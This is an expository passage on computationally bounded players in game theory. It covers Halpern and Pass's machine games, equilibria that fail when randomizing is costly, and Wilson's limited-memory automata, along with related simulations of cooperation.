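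For any particular number, though, some program does better than passing. If the number is prime, a program that just prints "prime" wins $2 without computing anything. In ordinary games, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each piece of private information the player might receive, but this example shows that it may not be when computation reduces the payoff. As with the program that stores the right digits of pi, a player could choose the program that prints "prime" only by luck or by already knowing the answer.

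Halpern and Pass also use machine games to explain cooperation over a known number of rounds. Each program receives the other player's previous move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory, while counting rounds does. If the payoffs in the table shrink by 10% each round, defecting only in the last of 100 rounds gains about 0.00003 points, so even a tiny penalty for memory outweighs the gain. In a game of 10 rounds, the same defection gains 0.35 points, so the penalty has to be at least that large to deter it. Defecting earlier doesn't help, because it gains one point and then loses at least two in the next round.

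Penalizing complexity protects cooperation in Halpern and Pass's model, where a player needs a counter to cheat at the end, but destroys it in Rubinstein's, where a player needs a state to punish cheating. It is therefore important to find out what real players find difficult. Halpern and Pass suggest showing players a counter of the rounds left. If players then cooperate less, remembering the round number was probably part of the difficulty.

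Without such tests, machine games have the same weakness as resource-rational models, because a theorist can turn any computable strategy into an equilibrium by putting a large enough penalty on all the others. Halpern and Pass admit this, but reply that switching strategies takes effort, so people do keep using ones they know aren't the best.

### When no equilibrium exists

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players can randomize. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass show that this equilibrium can disappear if randomizing lowers a player's payoff. This happens, for example, when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and using a program subtracts 1 from the player's payoff if it always plays the same move and 2 if it randomizes.

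1. Whatever the other player does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as any random mixture, and it costs 1 less. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium.
2. If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and could switch to the move that beats the other's. So fixed moves aren't an equilibrium either.

Rock-paper-scissors can lack an equilibrium even if randomizing carries no penalty for the first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because every probability it produces is a whole number divided by a power of two. But a player can come very close by tossing the coin twice, assigning three of the four equally likely results to rock, paper and scissors, and repeating both tosses after the fourth. If the player stops after many repeats and plays rock, the opponent can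 gain only a tiny amount. The players are then in an approximate equilibrium, which may be all that matters in practice.

Halpern and Pass prove that exact equilibria exist under either of two sets of conditions. Both sets require that each player has finitely many possible pieces of private information and that a program can compute the game's probabilities and payoffs to any accuracy.

| What is free | What else the theorem requires |
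|---|---|
| All computation, including randomizing | A limit on the length of the programs' outputs |
| Randomizing among programs | A finite list of non-random programs to choose from, which may differ in cost |

The proof for free randomizing treats each program on the list as a single strategy and subtracts the program's average cost from its payoff. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, but some games require irrational probabilities, and a program must be able to produce them. Halpern and Pass show that some equilibrium uses only probabilities that a program can compute to any accuracy. For example, to choose an action with probability 1/√2, a program can toss coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and stop once it can tell whether the number is below 1/√2. This takes two tosses on average, but no fixed number is always enough.

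The assumption that randomizing takes no computation is more plausible if the probabilities describe what players believe about each other, an interpretation due to Robert Aumann. Each player may then use a fixed program, as long as the others are unsure which one it is.

Sometimes a player needs only to look random to an opponent with limited computation. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often for the choices to be independent. In a simplified game by Halpern and Pass, the server tosses a few coins and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into a long sequence of serves. The receiver doesn't try to predict the sequence, because the small advantage from any feasible method is worth less than the effort. Neither player can gain by changing strategy. The example explains how imperfect randomness can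 persist, but not why players switch too often rather than too rarely.

### Deciding with only a few memory states

Limited memory also affects a person who faces no opponent. The economist Andrea Wilson studied a decision-maker who receives a long series of signals about an unchanging fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and must decide at some unpredictable time. An agent with unlimited memory would keep a count of each kind of signal. Wilson's agent is an automaton with N states. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes the best such automaton when the decision is likely to come late.

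The best automaton ignores all signals except the strongest for each side. Its states form a line from "innocent" to "guilty", and each strong signal may move the automaton one state towards the side that signal supports. When the automaton is at either end of the line, contrary evidence rarely moves it back.

An example shows why this reluctance helps. Suppose the automaton has five states, and each signal points to the truth 60% of the time. If the automaton moves after every signal, it ends up on the right side about 73% of the time, counting the middle state as a guess. If it leaves an end state after only one in a hundred contrary signals, this rises to about 83%, provided there are enough signals. In an end state, the automaton cannot record further evidence for that side, so it does better if it rarely moves in response to evidence against it.

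This produces two biases that psychologists have found in people. Suppose two jurors have states numbered 0 to 4, where 0 means convinced of innocence. The defendant is guilty, and the jurors start in states 1 and 2. Early evidence suggests innocence and moves each juror down one state. Later evidence points to guilt, and the second juror climbs to state 4, while the first stays in state 0. The same evidence has polarized two people who began with almost the same opinion. First impressions also matter, because both jurors might have reached the right verdict if the evidence of guilt had come first.

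In Wilson's model, these biases can result from making good use of a very small memory, just as resource-rational accounts explain anchoring as good use of limited time. But this explanation depends on people really having so little memory for the evidence, since the automaton would do better with more states and real jurors can take notes.

Halpern and colleagues studied an agent in a changing world that chooses, in each round, between a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. The times switch between good and bad with a probability of 0.001 per round. The agent never sees its payoffs, and gets a signal about the times only when it chooses the risky option. There are four possible signals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in bad times.

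Their automaton plays safe in its lowest state and takes the risk in all the others. It moves up after the most favourable signal, down after the least favourable one, and ignores the other two. From the lowest state, it occasionally moves up at random to try the risky option again. They chose the frequency of these trials to give the best results in their simulations:

| Agent | Average payoff per round |
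|---|---|
| Always takes the risk, or chooses at random | 0 |
| Automaton with 2 states | More than 0.15 |
| Automaton with 5 states | More than 0.4 |
| Agent that always knows whether times are good | 0.5 |

They also prove that if the world changes rarely enough, the payoff approaches the maximum as the number of states grows. An automaton in a changing world shouldn't stay in its end states as persistently as Wilson's does, because it has to detect when conditions worsen.

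The automaton tends to repeat its last choice, explores now and then, and relies on a few recent signals. Halpern and colleagues point out that the most successful model in a contest organized by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth to predict people's choices had the same three features. The similarity is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the automaton with people's choices in this task.

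### Who finds the best program?

In an equilibrium of a machine game, every player already has the best program. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they don't count the computation needed to find it, and Rubinstein likewise leaves out the computation needed to find the best rule. The search could be much harder than playing the game. In only ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has 2¹⁰²³ possible strategies, or about 10³⁰⁸. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is probably intractable for some games. Counting the computation used in the search leads back to the regress that bounded optimality was meant to avoid.

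One reply is that players learn which programs work. Halpern and Pass intend their model for players with enough experience to know how the programs behave on the relevant inputs. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has played the same game many times, but less so for someone facing a new problem. Learning also doesn't guarantee that players reach an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none if randomizing lowers a player's payoff, and whether BRIAs settle on one is an open question.

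Another reply is that evolution does the searching. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a simulation in which successful automata spread through a population over a finite number of rounds. The automata often defected at first but evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the researchers penalized larger automata, as Rubinstein's argument suggests, but survived when they penalized automata for changing state often.

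Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* reports a less favourable result. In his simulations, defectors eventually exploited and eliminated cooperators, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. He argues that cooperation did well in Robert Axelrod's simulation because the available strategies were restricted. Evolution can therefore select programs in place of a player who calculates the best one, but the result depends on which programs can arise, and a population may spend a long time away from equilibrium.

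Halpern and Pass suggest a model in which a player starts with a few familiar programs. One of these programs is thinking, which may produce new programs or better estimates of how well the known ones work. The player can stop at any time and act using the best program found so far. This model is closer to how a chess player looks for moves, but the player in the model still has to judge whether more thinking is likely to produce anything better.
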